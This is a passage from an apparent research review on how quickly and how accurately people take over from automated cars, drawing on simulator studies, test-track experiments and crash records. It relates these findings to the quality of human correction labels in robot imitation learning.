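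The same ambiguity arises in human-gated training. A person watching a robot fold shirts has little reason to hurry, because they are in no danger. If they take over five seconds after a mistake, they may have noticed it late, or they may have noticed at once and waited to see whether the robot would recover. The recording looks the same in both cases. Methods such as Expert Intervention Learning treat the supervisor's inaction as approval. This produces wrong labels if the supervisor noticed late, but if they chose to wait, they may have judged the robot's behaviour still acceptable.

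### The first input and the rest of the correction

When researchers measure takeover time, a tap on the brake counts as taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to prevent a collision. Such drivers can have very short takeover times. These times may even be a warning sign, because they typically occur in urgent situations, where several studies found that people also brake and steer more abruptly.

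Liang and colleagues call the time left after the first input the takeover buffer. Their 2025 preprint describes the ideal buffer as "a small positive number". In the journal version, they subtracted the average takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65, so the first input came less than a third of the way through the recommended time. The six-second figure is rough, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and the researchers may not have found the point at which more time stops helping. Liang and colleagues expect there to be such a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

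The first seconds of a takeover recording may therefore contain a poor correction. In training, a driver's first press of the brake would become a label, even if the driver had not yet decided how to avoid the obstacle.

### Slow and missing responses

Takeover times have a long upper tail, since nobody can respond in much less than half a second but some people take a very long time. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that Eriksson and Stanton measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent takeovers and argued that researchers should publish whole distributions. Most researchers still report means. Zhang and colleagues stress that collision risk depends on the slowest responses, not the average, so they decline to derive a safe time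 budget from their data.

The averages also leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time. Leaving them out makes drivers look faster than they are. Nine of Zeeb and colleagues' 89 drivers did not brake, although braking was the only way to avoid a collision, so the average braking times describe only the other 80.

A robot supervisor's delays may have a similar tail. If a supervisor usually takes over within two seconds but occasionally needs fifteen, the average delay will look acceptable even though the robot's bad behaviour occasionally goes uncorrected for fifteen seconds.

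### Simulators and participants who expect an event

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues note that people may sense less danger in a simulator and so respond more slowly. They expect most effects to have the same direction on real roads, but not necessarily the same size in seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from carmakers' records of takeovers in real cars.

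Expecting a takeover request, on the other hand, makes people faster. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list participants' knowledge that they were in an experiment among the limitations of this research. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers practised for ten minutes, including the takeover procedure. Each request then came at a random time 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, so drivers couldn't predict the exact moment but knew it was coming soon. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of their takeovers were not their first. People were a second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, so 2.72 seconds is probably too short for someone whose machine has worked without trouble for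 an hour. A robot operator who corrects mistakes every few minutes is more like the practised participants.

The operator also has to notice mistakes without a request to take over. Drivers had to do this in only 34 of the 520 experimental conditions. Takeover times in those conditions averaged 2.40 seconds, slightly less than with a request, probably because many of these drivers were supposed to be watching the road. In studies that tested both, drivers took 0.58 seconds longer without a request. Even without a request, researchers measured the delay from an event they had chosen. When a robot's grip loosens gradually, there may be no clear moment to measure from.

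## How much people understand of the situation when they take over

In driving experiments, people took over after 2.72 seconds on average. By then, a driver has begun to correct the car but may not yet know what is in the next lane. People watching short traffic clips needed about 7 to 12 seconds to learn how many cars were around them and where those cars were. When they had to choose an emergency manoeuvre after watching for 1 to 9 seconds, they chose wrongly about a quarter of the time.

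### Measuring situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants about the scene. The questions can cover all three parts of Endsley's definition. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025), for example, drivers answered two questions about what they had perceived, two about what it meant and two about what would happen next. In another version, participants recreate a top-down view of the scene by placing the other cars around their own, and researchers can measure how far each car is from its true position.

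Critics object that both versions test memory. A driver may notice a car, take it into account and forget it before being asked about it. Lu and colleagues mention evidence that people forget some cars' positions in the time it takes to report them. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2019) lists six problems with freezing the scene, including its reliance on what people can consciously recall.

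Defenders of situation awareness scores reply that the scores track how well people perform the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on 14 earlier reviews and 38 measurement tools, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for the alternatives. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive relation between awareness and task performance. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the scores measure only memory, but a moderate relation also means that many people who understand the situation well perform badly, and vice versa.

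Eye tracking doesn't require interrupting people or relying on their memory. De Winter and colleagues compare where people look with what is happening in the task, and report that this comparison predicts performance. But people can look at something without understanding it. *Exploring the impact of display types* acknowledges that a long look at a display can mean that the driver is paying attention or that the display is confusing. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tried to calculate awareness from eye movements in real time, but gave up because their software could not determine which of several distant cars a person was looking at, even with an accurate tracker and a head support.

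### What people learn in 20 seconds

In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. To separate the effect of viewing time from that of the traffic, Lu and colleagues showed half the participants a longer version of each clip and the other half a shorter version with the same ending.

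People learned different things at different speeds. They were about as good at placing cars in the correct lane after 3 seconds as after 20. Their count of the cars did not improve significantly after 7 seconds, and the positions they gave did not improve significantly after 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Eye movements help to explain this order, because people had to find a car before they could watch how it moved. For the first few seconds, they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they mostly watched the road.

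The 20-second result depends on how small the speed differences were. The other cars drove at the participant's speed or differed from it by 4.5 or 9 km/h. At a difference of 4.5 km/h, a car moves less than 9 metres relative to the participant in 7 seconds, which is hard to see from far away. In the 2020 experiment, where the differences were 20 km/h, speed judgements in ordinary traffic improved between 1 and 3 seconds but not significantly between 3 and 9. People therefore need longer to judge small speed differences than large ones. Someone supervising a robot would probably have the same difficulty with an object slipping slowly from its gripper.

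Participants who said that a clip was too short or the task too difficult did not make significantly more errors than the others. With about 30 people, the experiment could have missed a weak relation, but it gives little support for asking supervisors how well they understood a situation and discarding the corrections they were unsure about.

These times could be too short or too long for drivers in general. The participants came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have above-average spatial skills. They also knew a test was coming and had nothing else to do, and none of the cars changed lanes or braked. All of this would make them faster than ordinary drivers. But they watched a single monitor with a narrow field of view, and while placing the cars they may have forgotten some of what they had seen, which could make the times too long.

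### Choosing the right manoeuvre

Knowing where the other cars are helps a supervisor only if it leads to the right action. The 2020 experiment by Lu and colleagues tested whether it does, and comes closest in this research to measuring an error rate for corrections. They showed 32 people 28 animated clips from a car driving itself at 100 km/h in the middle lane. In 12 clips nothing was wrong. In the other 16, which lasted 1, 3, 6 or 9 seconds, the car ahead braked to a standstill. These clips ended about 20 metres behind it, less than a second before impact and too late to avoid a crash by braking. Cars in the neighbouring lanes blocked the way out on one side, both sides or neither. After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, only braking and doing nothing.

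After watching for 3 to 9 seconds, people chose correctly in about 95% of the clips without a hazard and 75 to 80% of those with one. Lu and colleagues describe accuracy after 1 second as poor in both cases. Judging from their totals, it was roughly 70%, assuming people did as well in the 12- and 20-second clips as in the 3- to 9-second ones.

The table breaks down the decisions for all clip lengths together.

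| Right response | Decisions | Correct | Braked instead | Steered wrongly or needlessly | Did nothing | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 128 | 99 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Steer right | 128 | 90 | 27 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Steer to either side | 128 | 92 | 26 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Only brake | 128 | 107 | – | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 384 | 348 | 11 | 18 | – | 7 |

People failed to choose correctly in 124 of the 512 decisions with a hazard, or 24%. In 76 of these cases they braked when they should have steered, which Lu and colleagues consider ineffective but reasonable, because braking at least softens the impact. In 16 cases, or 3% of the 512, they steered towards an occupied lane. In the other 32 they saw no need to act or did not answer in time. When there was no hazard, they still intervened in 29 of 384 cases, or about 8%.

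In the earlier worked example, fewer than two wrong labels in a hundred were enough to cancel DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning. An error rate of 24% is far above that, and so is even the 3% of decisions that would have caused a second collision, though by less. The comparison is loose because most of a training run is calmer than the last second before a crash, so the overall share of wrong labels would be much lower. But the errors would be concentrated in emergencies, where the original demonstrations help least.

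Most of the errors were also of the same kind, so a learner that averaged these decisions would brake more and steer less than it should. A learner that adopted the most common choice would do better, because the correct choice was more common than any single mistake in every type of situation in the table. But this requires several people's judgements of the same situation, and a takeover normally provides only one.

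The experiment is less informative about the value of extra time. In the clips with a hazard, accuracy did not improve significantly as clip length increased from 1 to 9 seconds. But Lu and colleagues point out that the cars blocking the neighbouring lanes became apparent only at the end, so viewers got the deciding information late even in the longer clips.

In a second part, participants could stop a clip as soon as they had decided what to do. They often stopped it before the hazard came close, and they rated these situations as less dangerous. The difference in accuracy between clips with and without a hazard became smaller and was no longer significant. Practice may explain some of this, because participants had already seen the clips in the first part. Still, it suggests an advantage for human gating, in which attentive supervisors can step in while the decision is fairly easy.

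### Why awareness and decisions were only loosely related

In the 2020 experiment, people who judged the cars' speeds more accurately tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of −0.43 between speed errors and decision quality. People who were better at counting and placing the cars did not decide better, with correlations close to zero.

One reason is that the score includes much that does not affect the decision. A car 80 metres ahead in another lane counts towards the score but has no bearing on which way to swerve. Lu and colleagues therefore also checked whether people had placed a car close beside their own, where it would block the way out. They found no clear relation between this and the choice people made either. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly steered right, 31% of them placed no car on the left. Those who made the wrong choice remembered the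 blocking car slightly more often.

Some participants may have acted on things they saw but could not later recall or place on a top-down view. Lu and colleagues also suggest that people followed habits, such as overtaking on the left. Their counts give this little support, since people steered right 59 times and left 33 times when both lanes were free. In an earlier experiment they cite, Gugerty found correlations of only 0.34 to 0.53 in magnitude between how well people remembered cars and how well they responded to hazards, even though each person completed 80 trials.

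A supervisor can therefore make the right correction before understanding the whole situation, provided they have seen the part that matters. A good description of the scene is also weak evidence of a good correction, so engineers who want to know whether a supervisor's labels are right have to check the supervisor's actions directly.

### Dangers that have not appeared yet

A latent hazard is a situation that could become dangerous although nothing has happened yet, such as a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. Spotting one is harder than noticing a stationary car straight ahead, because the driver has to understand the scene and predict how it could develop.

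*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) used a driving simulator to test how well people detect hazards after taking back control. Some participants drove throughout. The others did a task inside the car for more than a minute, with instructions not to look at the road. A tone then signalled that they should take over, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Eye tracking showed whether participants looked for the hazard. Those who drove throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those with 4 seconds' warning. Drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had driven throughout.

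Lu and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues (2018), who had 50 people play a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The car asked them to take over as it approached each of eight latent hazards. Participants with 4 seconds' notice looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%. No comparison group drove manually throughout, so it isn't clear how many hazards an ordinary driver would have looked at.

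In both experiments, looking at the right place counted as spotting the hazard, so people may have understood less than the results suggest. A supervisor who has just looked up can probably deal with a visible problem but is less likely to foresee the next one, and therefore less likely to correct the choice that leads to it.

### Acting before the picture is complete

A person who watched one of the clips for the length of an average takeover would have a fair idea of which lanes the cars were in, but would need several more seconds to count and locate them all. A driver has seen even less by then, because they spend part of that time looking up from another task. Before the 2017 experiment, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key once they had seen enough to feel safe taking over. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient.

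Drivers don't wait that long, even when they are allowed to. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in two simulators, at University College London and Loughborough University. Participants watched films, played Tetris, read, ate, drank or did nothing while the car drove itself for a few minutes. They then had 30 seconds to respond to a takeover request, and were told to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe. Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 to 5.3 seconds, depending on the activity and the simulator.

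They then looked mostly at the road ahead. Between the request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they spent an average of about a quarter of a second looking in the rear-view mirror and a third of a second in the right-hand mirror. Five people did not look in the mirrors in any of their trials. Some seem to have missed the reason for the request, which was either roadworks with a lower speed limit or the end of a traffic jam. In about 17% of cases in London and 10% in Loughborough, the driver never reached the appropriate speed. All the trials began with automated driving, so there is no comparison with ordinary driving, where the same people might have made some of these mistakes too.

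The display showed only an instruction for the driver to take control, but participants still looked at it. The Department for Transport suspects that they were looking for an explanation and recommends providing one. Explaining the request would also be easy in robot-gated training, where a specific condition, such as an unexpected force, already triggers the call to the supervisor.

The way drivers took control may also have mattered. In London, drivers only had to touch the wheel or pedals, and just 12% of those playing Tetris on a handheld phone had stopped the game and put the phone away. In Loughborough, drivers first had to say that they were ready, and 83% had stopped the game and put the phone away. The Loughborough group had only 24 people, and the simulators differed in other ways, so the spoken confirmation may not explain the gap. Requiring this step would probably delay takeovers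 slightly but might make the first seconds of a correction more reliable.

Other recent eye-tracking studies also found that people can respond quickly without being well informed. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked increasingly at the speedometer during a takeover, which may have delayed their attention to the road. *Highly automated driving* (2025) found that basic hand-eye coordination predicted a successful takeover, but more complex forms of visual attention did not. Some people may therefore take over smoothly because they steer well, even if they understand little of the scene.

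Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict a driver's response before the takeover request. They combined pupil size and two measures of eye movement from the five seconds before the request into a score. Drivers with higher scores pressed the takeover button sooner, and a model that also used age and other factors classified 82% of test trials correctly, though that is only about 18 of 22 trials. They also divided the trials at random, so the same driver could appear in both the training and the test data. They stress that the score is not a direct measure of awareness, and that pressing a button quickly does not guarantee a safe takeover. For now, such a score could at most help software predict how soon a supervisor will respond, not whether the correction will be right.

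### Supervisors who have been watching

Almost everyone in the clip and latent-hazard experiments started with no knowledge of the current traffic. The delays of 7 to 12 seconds therefore don't apply directly to a robot operator who has followed the whole run and only needs to take in what has changed. Participants in the British simulators who had nothing else to do, and so could watch the road, took over in 3.1 to 3.6 seconds. They hardly used the mirrors after the request either, but they may have checked them beforehand.

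Watching may still give a person a different understanding from controlling. Lu and colleagues cite two experiments on this, with mixed results. In one, people who drove a simulated car remembered the dangerous cars around them better than people who rode as passengers. In the other, drivers were slower to detect hazards than people who watched a video. Driving may help people remember what matters to their own actions while leaving them less attention for anything new. If so, a supervisor who is watching would notice some mistakes sooner than an operator at the controls, but would know less of the detail needed to correct them.

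An operator called to one of several robots has to find out where everything is and how it is moving, much as the clip viewers did. They may also need to work out what the robot was trying to do, which is less of a problem in a car that is just following its lane. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists 23 factors that affect a driver's awareness during a takeover, so the time the operator needs will vary with the task and the person. Unlike a car on a motorway, a robot arm can often stop and hold still, which would give the operator time to understand the situation before correcting it.

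## Missed, wrong and excessive interventions after automated driving

A supervisor who watches a machine the whole time can still fail to correct it. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers looked at an object in their lane and let the car hit it. Drivers who intervene sometimes respond wrongly, swerve much harder than an earlier response would have required, or steer unsteadily for half a minute afterwards.

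### Drivers who saw the object and left it to the car

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each sat in a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h, steering, accelerating and braking by itself almost flawlessly. The driver had to supervise it and intervene when necessary. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a stationary object, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. No warning sounded, and the driver had about 3 seconds before reaching the object.

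In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and the car braked by itself. Only one driver steered before the car braked. In the other two, the car did not brake, and Victor and colleagues tried to get drivers to supervise it better. Sixteen drivers read a manual about the car's limitations. Another 60 attended a half-hour lesson with videos, which explained that the car did not detect obstacles on the road. All 76 received reminders when they looked away for too long, and half of those who took the lesson also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

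| Instruction | Hands on wheel required | Object | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Lesson | No | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Lesson | No | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Lesson | Yes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Lesson | Yes | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of all the drivers, 28% crashed. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, though groups of 15 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and the hands-on-wheel rule kept their hands in place, but neither prevented the crashes.

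Victor and colleagues explain this as an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to avoid it, and half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed what they had learned beforehand. One driver was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. The test track may also have contributed, because some drivers said afterwards that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

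### How drivers who crashed differed from the rest

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time when they first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers had an early chance to notice the object, which was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead before the car in front hid it again.

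None of the 21 drivers who crashed braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. The 55 who avoided the object all had their hands on the wheel and had begun to steer at least a second before they reached it.

All 21 crashes happened among the 46 drivers who reported high trust. These drivers looked surprised at about the same time as those with low trust, more than 7 seconds before reaching the object. But they typically began to steer only 1.10 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.91 seconds for drivers with low trust. Trust therefore seems to have affected the decision to act more than how soon drivers noticed the problem. Slow noticing may still explain why some trusting drivers crashed and others did not. Those who crashed tended to look surprised later, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.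 Pipkorn and colleagues asked about trust only after the event, so the crash could have influenced the answers.

The drivers who waited approved of what they thought the car was about to do, but it then did something else. This is a problem for training methods that treat a supervisor's inaction as approval, such as Expert Intervention Learning.

### A missed drift

The 16 drivers who read the manual also experienced a less dramatic failure. Halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the lane to the left. Six of them did not steer back, and the car returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds.

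For training, such a miss can be worse than a collision. Engineers will notice a crash and can mark it as a failure, but they may overlook a drift that ends harmlessly. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, a method that learns from inaction would label 80 to 180 decisions made in the wrong lane as good driving.

The drift does not seem to have made these 16 drivers more careful. Five of them hit the bag a quarter of an hour later, about the same proportion as among the drivers who took the lesson but experienced no drift. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers had regained their trust by then, or that experiencing one kind of failure does not prepare people for another.

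Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested expectations more directly by giving 96 drivers training that described the car's steering system accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. On public roads, drivers whose training described a capable system took their hands off the wheel more, however capable it really was. But the training did not affect how quickly they responded when the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. After that surprise, drivers in all groups watched the road and held the wheel more, although their trust did not fall significantly. This is encouraging for robot operators, who see frequent mistakes, but the Swedish experiments show that greater attention does not guarantee that people will intervene.

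A driver's earlier behaviour may show when their inaction is unreliable. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the full drives of 54 of the Swedish participants. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road less, to keep their gaze unusually concentrated on its centre, or to respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but it would have to be tested on new drivers before engineers could use it to decide when to trust a lack of intervention in a recording.

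### Responses that do not fit the failure

Some failures require a response that people find unnatural. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the car braked for a nonexistent obstacle, and drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers did not, although half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car manual. This fits the video-clip experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which people often braked when they should have steered. If supervisors lean towards caution, they will correct a reckless policy more reliably than an overcautious one, and a policy that brakes for no reason may receive few labels that mark continuing as the correct action.

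In another scenario in the same study, drivers made the right kind of response but made it too late. When the steering system reached its limit in a bend, all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane. They needed 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to begin steering, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel.

Drivers can also steer without intending a correction. In the first Swedish experiment, six of the 30 drivers steered away from the inflatable car, but two of them were unaware that they had done so. Software that records every movement of the wheel as a takeover would not distinguish these two movements from deliberate ones.

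### Why late takeovers are abrupt

Drivers tend to respond later under automation than when they drive themselves, even when they are supposed to be watching. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that simulator drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later under level 2 automation and had less time before a collision. In manual driving, most acted before the hazard became pressing.

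The remaining time largely determines how hard a driver has to steer. Suppose a car must move sideways by a distance d in the t seconds before it reaches an obstacle. If it accelerates sideways for half that time and slows its sideways movement for the other half, the required acceleration is 4d/t², so halving the time quadruples the acceleration.

In Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment, drivers began to steer with an average of 2.73 seconds left when the time budget was 5 seconds, and 3.35 seconds left when it was 7. To move over by a 3.5-metre lane, they would have needed sideways accelerations of about 1.9 and 1.2 metres per second squared respectively, or about 50% more with the shorter budget. A driver who was already in control and began to steer one second into the 5-second budget would have needed only 0.9 metres per second squared.

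These idealised figures roughly agree with what happened. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports that drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment produced accelerations two to three times as high as those of people driving manually, and that some left their lane. The measure was the square root of the sum of the squared maximum accelerations from braking and steering, so maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared and a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 give a combined value of 5. Since the idealised calculation produces a doubling from lost time alone, these results do not prove that automation made the drivers less skilful.

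An abrupt input can also be a correct label. A hard swerve may be the best response when only two seconds remain. It becomes excessive when the driver turns further than necessary, or when a policy copies the swerve in a similar situation with more time. Maximum acceleration alone can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show what a good driver would have done from the same position.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) analysed the timing and quality of takeovers in 51 experiments on level 3 automation and found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets make takeovers worse. One possible reason is that people use up part of any extra time before they act, as Gold and colleagues' drivers did.

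There was stronger evidence that drivers took over less well when they had been doing another task, particularly one that used the eyes and hands, as driving does. Giving drivers additional information during the takeover had no effect in the forms researchers had tried. This weakens the case for explaining a takeover request to a supervisor, although a robot operator may need an explanation more than a driver who can see the road.

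Shi and Bengler (2022) compare this review with two others, by Zhang and colleagues and by Soares and colleagues, which apparently also included level 2. All 36 simulator studies that Soares and colleagues found suitable reported takeover times, but only nine reported the time to collision and eight the crash rate. There is therefore far less evidence about whether corrections succeed than about when they begin. Crash rates were lower in simple experiments where drivers had no other task and in less realistic simulators. An average across such different experiments is little help in predicting how often a particular supervisor will fail.

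### How long steering takes to settle

Drivers can be unsteady at first even when a takeover involves no danger. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. The driver then steered for a minute before the automation resumed.

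Merat and colleagues divided this minute into 5-second intervals and measured how much the car's position in its lane varied and what share of the steering consisted of rapid corrections. For the first 10 seconds, drivers made few corrections and the car's position hardly varied. Both measures then rose sharply for 10 to 15 seconds and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off.

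Merat and colleagues interpret the calm at the beginning as a delay before drivers really resumed control, so it was probably not a sign of good driving. During this delay, the car presumably continued on the course the automation had set. The exaggerated corrections that followed suggest that drivers were compensating for small errors that had built up in the meantime, or relearning how strongly the car responded.

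Drivers looked at the road more steadily and made more steering corrections when the automation switched off at fixed intervals than when it switched off because they were looking away. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to. However, either surprise or inattention could explain the difference. The analysis also did not include a drive without automation, so it cannot show whether the steering after 40 seconds was as good as usual.

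These times are from calm handovers. A driver with a stationary car three seconds ahead cannot wait 10 seconds to steer, and most of the Swedish drivers steered around the object. But many corrections in human-gated training are calm too, because the supervisor steps in when a robot begins to go wrong and then returns control.

It is hard to choose which seconds of a calm takeover a policy should copy. If a supervisor steers like Merat and colleagues' drivers and hands back control after 10 seconds, the recording contains hardly any active steering. If the supervisor keeps control for 25 seconds, exaggerated corrections may make up more than half of the recording. A policy that copies them could learn to weave, as Spencer and colleagues' model car did when they trained it on takeovers alone. After 40 seconds the steering is steady, but by then the car is usually back in the kind of situation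 that ordinary demonstrations already cover.

Discarding everything before the steering settles would therefore also discard the recovery, which the policy most needs to learn. Engineers would do better to keep the car's return to its line and remove the swings that follow. A robot arm may settle much faster or more slowly than a car, so they would have to measure the settling time of their own machine instead of using the 40 seconds.

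### When drivers took over well

Drivers did much better in the same emergency when the car issued a takeover request beforehand. Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the event with the inflatable car, using a system that was fully responsible for driving until it issued the request. Thirty-three drivers could read or use their phones during the 30-minute drive. The request came 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the object, which was 6 or 15 seconds before the car in front swerved aside.

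None of them hit it. Nor did any of 15 drivers who steered throughout and used automation only to control their speed, which shows that an alert driver could avoid the object. In the earlier experiments, 8 of the 30 drivers who encountered the inflatable car after the lesson hit it. Drivers who were free to look away therefore did better than drivers who had to keep watching. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although no crashes among 33 drivers is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9%.

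The request gave drivers time to put down what they were holding and grasp the wheel, and it also made clear that they were now responsible for the driving. The comparison can't separate their effects. Both are reasons to use robot-gated training, but only for problems the robot detects. The car in the earlier experiments gave no warning because it did not detect the object, and a policy most needs a human supervisor for the mistakes it does not detect.

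Practice may help too. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 drivers pass through a simulated road-work zone on a test track three times, once in manual driving and twice after automated driving. The car requested a takeover 5 to 6 seconds before the zone came into view. Pipkorn (2022) reports in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that nobody hit a cone and that people drove about as well after automation as they did manually. However, they had already practised the route through the zone. Four drivers also needed a second attempt to switch off the automation after 14 minutes of automated driving, but none did after 4.5 minutes.

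Pipkorn gives two reasons why simulator studies found more severe effects. Drivers in a simulator may not feel the forces they produce, which could lead them to brake and steer harder. In most of these studies, the takeover request also came at the moment the hazard appeared, so drivers had to use part of the time they had for the manoeuvre to get ready.

### Whether staged emergencies exaggerate the errors

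*Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) argues that most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving. At 120 km/h, a car that gives 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle must detect it 233 metres away. A car that could do this reliably should also be able to brake by itself, so it would have no reason to hand a dangerous situation to a distracted person.

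They suspect that researchers favour time budgets of 5 to 7 seconds because these produce convenient data. With less time, some participants would crash and provide no usable driving measurements, and with much more, takeover times would be long and scattered. If so, the error rates in these experiments partly reflect how hard the researchers chose to make the task. The 28% crash rate likewise partly reflects such a choice, since the object reappeared only three seconds ahead. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) also found that people's delays and steering corrections varied systematically with the severity of a steering failure and with how mentally occupied they were.

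But staged experiments can also make people look better than they are. De Winter and colleagues calculated that participants drove for an average of 51 minutes, including practice, and half of the experiments lasted no more than 36 minutes. This leaves little time for boredom or fatigue, whereas a robot operator may work for hours.

Robots in training also make most of their mistakes in less dramatic situations than a collision at 70 km/h. The situation in these experiments most like those mistakes is probably the slow drift into the next lane, which 6 of 16 drivers did not correct. With so few drivers, the true rate could be between about 15% and 65%, but even at 15%, many mistakes would be missing from the training data.

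## Takeovers on public roads and in cockpits

Participants in takeover experiments drove for less than an hour on average, but many people now supervise automated cars for months or years. In records from public roads, trained test drivers took over in about a second, while some ordinary drivers hit objects that had been in view for five seconds or more. These records can't show how often people take over in time, because the test drivers' records cover only takeovers and the crash files cover only crashes.

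### Trained test drivers in California

Companies that tested self-driving cars on California's roads had to report every disengagement, when the automation stopped driving and the test driver took control. Early reports also had to include how long the driver needed to take over, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the records from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, these records cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds found in experiments, most of which used simulators.

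The first year's reports help explain the difference. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found exact reaction times for 652 system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz cars, and the average was 0.84 seconds. The test drivers were formally trained, watched the road constantly and had instructions to take over whenever they felt it necessary. Timing started when the car alerted them, so the figures don't include the time it takes to notice a problem without an alert. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and some gave only an upper limit, such as "less than one second". Even among these drivers, the standard deviation was 0.82 seconds, almost as large as the average, so a few probably took several seconds.

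Expert robot operators are more like these test drivers than like the people in most simulator studies. The California times may therefore be a fair guide to how fast an operator responds when a robot signals that it needs help, but not to how fast an operator notices a mistake without a signal.

Google also checked whether its drivers had been right to step in. It reported 69 takeovers that drivers had started themselves and simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. Thirteen would have ended in a collision, and the other 56 involved dangers such as failing to yield to a pedestrian. An ordinary recording of a correction doesn't show what would have happened without it. However, Google reported only the takeovers it considered necessary for safety, so the figures don't show how often its drivers intervened unnecessarily.

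### Drivers who crashed

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the regulator's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for less than 2 seconds in 8 crashes, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, and at least 10 seconds in 19. More than half of the drivers had at least 5 seconds. The distracted drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator began to brake after about 2 seconds when they had that much time.

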